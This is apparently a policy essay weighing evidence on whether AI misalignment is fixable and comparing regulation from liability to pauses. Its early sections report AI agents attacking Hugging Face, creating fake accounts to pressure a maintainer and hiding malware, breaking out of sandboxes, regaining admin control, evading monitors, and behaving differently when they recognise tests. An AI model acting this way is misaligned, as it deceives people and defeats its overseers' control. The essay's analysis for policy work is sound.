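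The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants future investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address its cause. If OpenAI retrained the model without those runs and the misbehaviour disappeared, that would be strong evidence of a fixable defect.

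### Several incidents, perhaps one cause

In 2026, models did harmful things nobody had asked for in both the Hugging Face attack and a set of AISI tests the same month. The tests covered seven models in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. Forkast reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

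In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) investigated, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer into accepting it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that when someone pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

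One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by running simulated versions of the same evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

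Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The rate of four in 481 million is low partly because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) when AISI gave it that opportunity. A regulator needs the rate per opportunity, which developers seldom publish.

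The Hugging Face attack, the AISI incident and Anthropic's four cases all happened in tests of hacking ability with safeguards removed, and four of the six had the same faulty set-up. It would be a serious mistake for a regulator to treat them as six independent signs with a ratio of 2 each, which would multiply the odds by 64 and raise its estimate from 5 to 77 per cent. The AISI incident does add some evidence, because it involved another developer's model and the deception of a real person. A combined ratio of about 3 is easier to defend. It raises the estimate from 5 to 14 per cent, which is enough for licensing but not for a pause.

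Anthropic made a comparable adjustment in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

If danger grows faster than developers can repair it, each stronger model should misbehave more than the last, even after repairs. In the best recent series of measurements, misbehaviour instead fell from each model to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. To solve most of them, a model had to escape. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent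 of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

Mythos 5.2 is also the strongest of the three. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it found security flaws at about twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 broke the rules slightly more often, in 5.1 per cent of scenarios. Taken at face value, such a steep fall in rule-breaking in a stronger model is perhaps three times as likely if misalignment is fixable as if it is a danger of capability itself. This likelihood ratio of 1/3 would cancel out the evidence from the summer's incidents and return the regulator's estimate to 5 per cent.

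Risk can rise even as violations become rarer, if each one does more harm. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent would leave expected harm unchanged if the average violation became about 12.6 times as harmful. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in April when it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also probably its greatest alignment risk, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains. The company compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up on more dangerous slopes.

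AISI's results from December show how the two trends can coexist. Its researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's account of the study, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. Anthropic measured how often a model breaks out unprompted, whereas AISI measured how well it does so on request. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to escape than its predecessors, but better at escaping when told to.

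Developers can easily explain away such changes one at a time, but the evidence can add up. Five independent signs with a ratio of only 1.3 each would take a regulator from 5 to 16 per cent. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the same release, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic presents each model's risk as a small change from the last one's. Anthropic accepted that the model's greater covert abilities weakened parts of its safety argument, but kept its conclusion. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the result, but fears that this method could let Anthropic keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible.

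### Repairs that last and repairs that don't

Some repairs work only in part. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that developers can fairly easily train language models not to make harmful statements about a demographic group. But these models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people.

Successful repairs of familiar faults in today's models do little to separate the diagnoses, because people who believe in an intrinsic danger expect them too. They predict trouble in much stronger systems, from faults that nobody has yet described. A repair would be much better evidence that misalignment is fixable if it kept working, unchanged, as the models grew.

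METR's account also describes a failed repair. By 26 June, before the attack, agents had gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI system for distributing software and were using it to leave each other messages. OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on fixing the vulnerability, wiped the messages on 6 July and restarted testing the next day. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and had regained administrator control by 13 July.

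Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on safeguards around a model, so this episode is stronger evidence against their view than for MIRI's. OpenAI had changed the model's surroundings but left its behaviour alone, and no stronger model was involved. The episode is also part of the same incident as the attack, so a regulator who has already counted the attack should give it little extra weight.

Christiano describes a more worrying failure, in which a model that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no available remedy is reliable yet. If this kind of learning is common, a repair can improve the test results without removing the fault.

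### When a model recognises the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Recognising a test is not misbehaviour, and a capable system should notice when a scenario looks artificial, so both diagnoses predict more of this as models improve. On its own, the 96 per cent figure is therefore about equally likely under either diagnosis, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

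Test recognition matters because it can make a pass worthless as evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 30 per cent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and would lower a regulator's estimate from 24 to 9.5 per cent, below the threshold for licensing. But if the dangerous model behaves well because it recognises the test, it might also pass 90 per cent of the time, and a pass would leave the estimate at 24 per cent. Apollo Research (2026) warns that test recognition is harder to detect in stronger models because they are better at hiding it.

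The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model acted differently because of its suspicion, but another measure comes closer. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

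cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Either is possible. A model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or attack people because it has concluded that they are not real, as Mythos 5 did. Test recognition can therefore hide a danger or exaggerate one.

### A repaired model or a hidden fault

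The fall in sandbox violations is the hardest evidence to interpret. Anthropic may have trained the model to respect limits in general, or only when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 broke the limits less often than its predecessors but more often said it suspected a test, so the results fit both explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

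If the repair is real, the regulator who started at 5 per cent and gave the summer's incidents a combined ratio of 3 should return to 5 per cent, and no new rule is justified. If the clean result is no evidence of a repair, the regulator's estimate stays at 14 per cent, which justifies licensing.

Asking the model would do little to tell the two diagnoses apart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Reading their written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. In AISI's December study, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no steps when solving mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also plan without leaving a record.

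A better experiment would keep the task the same and change whether the model recognises it as a test. Researchers could remove the artificial details that give a test away, or suppress the internal signals that accompany recognition. If Mythos 5.2 still broke out in about 3 per cent of scenarios, the repair would probably be real. If the rate climbed back towards 39 per cent, the training would mostly have taught the model to behave well when it recognises a test.

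Internal signals can also expose a specific deception. During testing, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Anthropic's tools translated its internal state as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The case suggests that investigators can catch some hidden faults in current models, though it does not show how many they miss.

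Developers could run a blind trial to replace the regulator's guessed ratio with a measured one. Suppose they train 20 models to have a hidden fault and 20 to be sound, and investigators who don't know which are which pass 4 of the faulty ones and 18 of the sound ones. A faulty model would then be 0.22 times as likely to pass as a sound one (0.2/0.9), and a pass would lower the regulator's estimate from 24 to 7 per cent. If the investigators passed 16 of the faulty models, the ratio would be 0.89 and a pass would lower the estimate only to 22 per cent.

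Blind trials are limited because faults that engineers plant may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Anthropic already uses related evidence. The outline of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong. It lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Investigators would therefore have to repeat the trial for each substantially stronger model.

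### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Many politicians and researchers say AI policy should be "evidence-based". In 2024, California's governor and several of its members of Congress opposed an AI safety bill, partly because nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

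Their main reason is that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with its Bing chatbot. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Lawyers also commonly advise staff not to describe dangers in writing, because a court might later read what they wrote.

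In terms of likelihood ratios, Casper and colleagues' point is that a shortage of warning signs is weak evidence of safety when nobody has to look for them or report them. A high standard of proof makes the problem worse. Starting from a probability of 5 per cent, a government that demanded 95 per cent certainty would need evidence with a combined ratio of 361, whereas 3.8 is enough to justify the pause in the example.

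They also suspect the motives of some who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used similar arguments to delay regulation for years. Five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had ties to AI companies or other technology firms that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. The other 12 include Narayanan, who has long had doubts about forecasting catastrophe.

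Bommasani and colleagues can reasonably reply that they want a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and that they support incident reporting, monitoring and a registry in the meantime. Like the action threshold, their standard requires more evidence for more drastic rules, but a standard based on that alone would still be too strict for the worst dangers.

They also propose a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Casper and colleagues find the proposal too vague to act on. Transformer says it shares the idea behind "if-then" commitments, under which companies and governments agree in advance to impose certain restrictions if a dangerous capability appears. It adds that preparing the law only after the capability appears could take another 24 months.

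The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they go about it, such as duties to register models, report incidents and admit outside assessors. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing the first kind, but they see it as a reason to adopt the second kind now, because those rules produce the missing evidence with little burden. Someone who wants strong evidence before a pause should therefore want these rules even more than someone who would pause today.

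The 2026 incidents support Casper and colleagues on this point. OpenAI chose to admit METR's investigators, set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Evidence can also take months to surface. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

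## What each level of regulation does, from liability to a pause

A town can protect a wooden fence from a neighbour's bonfire by forbidding fires within ten metres of it, or by letting the neighbour decide where to light the fire and making them pay if the fence burns. The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). His comparison helps show where lawsuits against AI developers are enough and where a government needs a stricter rule.

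### Where lawsuits are enough

Shavell argued that liability works best when the person taking the risk understands it better than a regulator would and could pay for the worst harm, and when victims could find and sue that person. He also compared what each system costs to run. Liability is usually cheaper, because courts deal only with accidents, while inspectors have to check careful people too.

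Liability is a good rule for harms like an AI travel agent booking 500 hotel rooms by mistake. The hotel knows whom to sue, the developer can pay, and the developer's engineers understand the fault better than any official would. This holds whether misalignment in more powerful systems is a fixable defect or a danger of capability itself.

For a catastrophe, most of the answers change. The developer could not pay, and the victims might not know whom to sue. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company locked them out without knowing whose they were. Regulation also costs relatively little here, because only a few companies train the strongest models. The question about knowledge is harder, because developers know much more than officials about how they built a system, but if the danger is intrinsic, they may not know whether it is safe either. Liability relies on a developer being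 able to find and repair the defect when faced with a large enough bill.

Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together. Congress may do so. Drafts of a revised Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A legislature can repeal a liability law without closing an agency, but the law's effects can last longer than the law itself. Patenting of medical implants took four to five years to recover after Congress protected the suppliers from liability.

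### Rules that make developers disclose

If developers know more than officials, a government can order them to share what they know. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

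Amodei says Anthropic supported these laws before it supported anything stricter because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required the wrong tests. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules. He says requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while the rules omit some of the biggest risks.

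There is a good argument for starting with disclosure, which can be justified with little evidence of danger and is useful whether misalignment is a fixable defect or a danger of capability itself. But disclosure reduces risk only if somebody acts on the information. A law that punishes developers for breaking their own plans also gives them a reason to promise very little. Regulators can limit this by setting minimum requirements for what the plans contain, which turns a disclosure rule into a safety standard.

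Standards can also cover how people use AI systems. WLRN reports that two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Officials can revise guidelines like these quickly when a test proves useless.

### Permission before release

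Licensing reverses the burden of proof. A developer must persuade an official to approve a model before releasing it, whereas under a disclosure law the developer may release it unless somebody can show that the developer has broken a rule.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential early proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that models can spread quickly. It calls for a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report, and enforcement, possibly through licensing. Its minimum standards are a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring afterwards.

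Amodei's plan of June 2026 borrows from aviation regulation. Developers would have to submit models above a computing-power threshold for testing by a government agency, or by private testers that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

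Amodei does not specify what happens if officials fail to decide. The model can then go on sale if the government has only a veto, but not if the developer needs a permit. American drug law moved from a veto to a permit in 1962, when Congress removed the deadline by which the FDA had to object. A legislature that wants prior approval without open-ended delay can require a permit but set a deadline for the decision, and allow more time only if the agency explains what it still needs to know.

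Licensing assumes that some powerful systems are safe and that tests can identify them. To justify licensing, a government needs evidence that a bad release would be hard to reverse. It also needs evidence that its tests work, such as results from blind trials with deliberately faulty models. If the tests cannot separate safe systems from dangerous ones, an honest agency can only approve everything or refuse everything. Aviation licensing is an imperfect precedent because an aircraft endangers few people before it flies, whereas an AI system might escape during development. A licence that covers only release would come too late to prevent such an escape.

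### A bill that licenses the auditors

The main federal bill on advanced AI is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would license auditors but still let developers release models without approval.

It would apply most strictly to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor, who would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This resembles the action threshold, so auditors would face the same difficulty in estimating probabilities. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct,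 so an auditor who badly underestimated a risk could lose the licence but would probably not pay damages.

An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a first order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with new findings, so a suspension could last 135 days before the Secretary had to justify it again. The developer could demand a hearing, but except on constitutional grounds, no court could review the first order before the final one, so the developer could wait 45 days for a judge to examine the reasons.

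Those periods are much longer than the 19 days that Anthropic withdrew its models in June. Even so, the bill would have improved on what happened then, because an order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. The bill would also be the only legal basis on which federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this by giving another reason, such as foreign access to the model.

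The bill works best when a danger is visible, because a model that behaved well until it could escape would give the Secretary little basis for calling the risk imminent. The bill's coverage could also shrink over time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build dangerous models below that threshold.

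The July bill would also override some state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. Under Trahan's new summary, dated 19 November, the bill would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no new bill text has followed.

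Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the revised version would add audits of AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before 3 January, when a new Congress begins, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

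### What the president authorised, and what he did not

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), goes less far than the bill. It directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

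The order adds that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so an agency cannot cite this part as authority for a licensing scheme. The wording does not prevent Congress from creating a licence, and it did not stop officials from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A licensing law would be harder to remove, because Congress would have to vote to repeal it and companies that already held licences might lobby to keep them.

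Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a true licence for AI companies, modelled on bank regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Every company would have to seek approval again after ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be tested in isolated government facilities and approved before release.

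Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company". It would also put labour representatives on company boards and ban owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. These two measures might be good policy for other reasons, but they would do little to show whether a model is safe. They would also give opponents more reasons to fight the parts of the framework that could show this.

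### Limits on computing power

When regulators cannot trust safety tests, they can limit how fast AI improves. They then have to measure a company's computing power or the age of its models, which is easier than measuring a model's goals. A capability limit therefore requires different evidence from a licence, such as repairs that stop working on stronger models, models that recognise when they are being tested, or AI systems doing so much of the research that humans cannot check it.

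One of several limits proposed in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require a developer to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for building stronger models. The developer would keep most of its revenue, and customers would keep the models they already use.

Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from work that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make developers publish the results and most of the code from the 25 per cent safety share. If a company used this share to build a stronger model, it would pay for all the computing power and its rivals would get the benefits. But too much openness would discourage companies from testing safety methods on their most advanced and secret code.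 The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5 per cent share, adjusting the publication rules, and raising the share once those rules work.

A company could evade the customer share by paying an outside firm to run its models and sell back the output as training data. The proposal therefore forbids developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as a company adds chips. In Gan's model, a developer's computing power doubles every six months. Cutting the share used for stronger models from half to 5 per cent initially reduces the computing power they get by nine-tenths, but after about 20 months, 5 per cent of the larger total equals what the developer used before. The AI Futures Project also expects published safety research to help capability as much as another 5 per cent would. If so, the developer would return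 to its old level after about 14 months.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed share provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. A regulator could test models' capabilities repeatedly and lower the 5 per cent share as they improve. Companies might then train their models to do badly on those tests, so auditors would need to examine the training as well as the scores.

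### Limits on AI that builds AI

Another option is to stop developers from using their newest models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every five months. If its researchers had to wait 90 days before using each model, the model could still help build the next one for about two months. With a nine-month wait, they would spend most of their time using a model two generations older than the newest. Customers could use each new model much earlier than the researchers, so the public would have time to notice problems before it helped design later models.

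The rule is meant to prevent a misaligned model from sabotaging research or giving the next model its own goals. It slows development more when AI does more of the research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

An age limit is easy to check, but auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. A programmer who asks a new model to fix a data-centre bug might be doing ordinary maintenance or speeding up the next training run. The limit also ends automatically once a model is old enough, whatever regulators have learned about it, so a model that was too dangerous to help with research in month eight could do so in month nine.

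### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project considers a direct limit on risk the best option in principle, though hard to carry out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to keep its risk below a set level, such as 1 per cent a month.

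The AI Futures Project gives the inputs for this figure but not the calculation. It assumes three companies and uses the example that Gan drew on, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover and regulation reduces that to about 40 per cent. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risk *m* is the same in each, the chance of getting through them all is

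(1 − *m*)⁵⁴ = 0.6,

which gives *m* ≈ 0.0094, or roughly 1 per cent a month for each company. At full speed, the same calculation gives about 2.5 per cent.

But careful development would probably take longer than 18 months. If it took 30, it would use up the year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent monthly risk over that time would have almost a 60 per cent chance of causing a takeover. To keep the total risk to 40 per cent, each could run a risk of only about 0.6 per cent a month. Regulators would therefore need an overall limit as well as a monthly one, and would have to lower the monthly limit if more companies joined or development took longer.

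Even a 1 per cent risk is very high by other industries' standards. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 per cent risk spread over a month is almost 14,000 times that limit each hour, and the possible loss is far greater than one aircraft.

A risk ceiling would reward companies for choosing safer methods, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to control. A fixed computing share gives them no direct credit for either. The ceiling's main weakness is that it depends on risk estimates, which may differ widely. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 per cent, the average is 1.85 per cent and the company fails, but it would pass easily if the government used the middle estimate. Companies would press assessors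 for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A computing limit that is the same for every company is harder to abuse.

### Stopping one system, stopping for a while, and stopping for good

Politicians often use "pause" for three different measures. An emergency shutdown stops one system because of something it has done or might soon do. A pause stops all developers from building more capable systems for a limited time, while a ban stops them indefinitely.

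The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is an example of a rule for emergency shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year.

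The bill might not have covered the attack that led to it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is better here because it covers development and internal use.

A shutdown power depends on people noticing the danger in time and still controlling the system. To use it, officials need evidence about only that system, and they can switch the system back on once its developer has fixed the problem. The power offers little protection against a system that has already copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

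A pause rests on a different assumption, that time will help. Safety researchers might find a repair, or governments might build better tests, before development resumes. The case for a pause should therefore include evidence that known repairs are failing and that a delay would be useful. If researchers had no promising ideas, a six-month pause would mostly postpone the same decision.

The AI Futures Project would enforce a simple pause by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve existing models to customers. They could not train new models, and spare chips would sit idle. Staff could still improve their methods on paper, and companies might prepare large amounts of training data to use when the pause ended. A government can lift a pause quickly, but the spare chips and new ideas would remain. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because development could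 move very fast once restrictions end. The regulator should therefore plan a gradual restart with a computing share.

A lasting ban makes sense only if more time is unlikely to make the systems safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. A summary of the plan quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Sanders and Casar announced the plan on 3 September and introduced the bill later that month, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026). The bill has not become law.

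The definition would be hard to apply. Current models exceed most people at some tasks, such as finding security flaws, so a court would have to decide which tasks count and how many. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason objects that this would make today's AI illegal. A narrower definition would be less likely to outlaw existing products, but developers could then get much closer to superintelligence before the ban applied. Congress could repeal the ban if researchers solved the problem, though the ban might prevent some of the research needed to show that they had.

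### Enforcing a halt through chips

A government can enforce a halt through computing power because training an advanced model takes too much of it to hide easily. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. A developer would need a little over three months to reach the 10²⁶ calculations at which SB 53 applies if it had 30,000 chips, but about eight years if it had 1,000 chips at a hidden site.

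Better methods weaken this kind of control. If developers learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, the hidden site would need less than ten months. A computing limit therefore has to fall as methods improve, but the FRONTIER Act cannot lower its threshold.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. The AI Futures Project thinks that, within one country, auditors working inside the companies could check this, backed by whistleblowers and heavy penalties for cheating. The government could introduce a basic scheme with little preparation. Cryptographic proofs and secure areas on chips could later confirm what a company was running without revealing its secrets.

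Recent American export controls show how hard it is to track chips abroad. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address the loophole. A week later, the department put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed was a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Location checks would also help enforce a pause, but they cannot show whether a chip is being used to serve customers or to train a new model.

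An international halt needs stronger proof of compliance because a government has more ways to cheat than a company. Inspectors could attach devices to data-centre networks to look for the traffic patterns of training, or modify the machines so they can only run existing models. They would also have to search for undeclared computing power. The AI Futures Project expects that countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips temporarily if they agreed to stop before preparing any of this.

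How long a pause can last also depends on who takes part. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months. But China would need about a year to catch up if the United States paused, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. The United States could pause for several months on its own, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

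### Stricter rules can be easier to run

A strict rule can be easier to run than a milder one. A licensing agency has to hire experts, design tests and judge each model, while an inspector enforcing a complete halt mainly has to check that nobody is training a new model. This is an objection to the idea that governments should move through the levels of regulation one at a time.

Because of this objection, the AI Futures Project prefers to start with a short pause, followed by either computing shares or an age limit, and finally a ceiling on monthly risk. The restrictions become more flexible at each stage as regulators learn how to run them. The project would let a government skip the pause if dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away.

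The objection is right that a pause is easy to administer, but an unnecessary pause can still do a lot of damage. It withholds the benefits of every stronger model, including the safe ones, whereas a good licensing system blocks only the models that fail its tests. In an emergency, a government without a testing agency may have no better choice than a short pause. If it has a year to prepare, it should build an agency that can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

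A government can also combine several rules. Liability can stay in force at every level, because AI systems will still cause ordinary harms during a pause. A shutdown power is useful alongside disclosure rules or a licence. The AI Futures Project advises against combining its computing shares with its age limit, but a required share for safety research could work with either.

Some combinations of laws would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would prevent any other law from authorising federal action over an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to it. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, companies could argue that Homeland Security had no power to order a shutdown over such a risk. Congress could prevent this by naming one official to decide and requiring the other department to share its evidence.

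A government can skip licensing and go straight from disclosure to a limit on computing power, but it should not skip inspection. Officials cannot enforce a computing share, an age limit or a halt if they rely on what companies choose to tell them. Trained auditors with access to the companies are useful under every rule stricter than liability and take time to recruit, so they are worth paying for before anyone has settled how dangerous AI is.

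| Rule | What the law does | What it assumes about misalignment | Evidence that would justify it | Main way it fails | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability** | Makes developers pay for harm | Developers can find and repair the defect | AI systems harm other people | Developers cannot pay for a catastrophe | Easily, though companies may be slow to return to a market |
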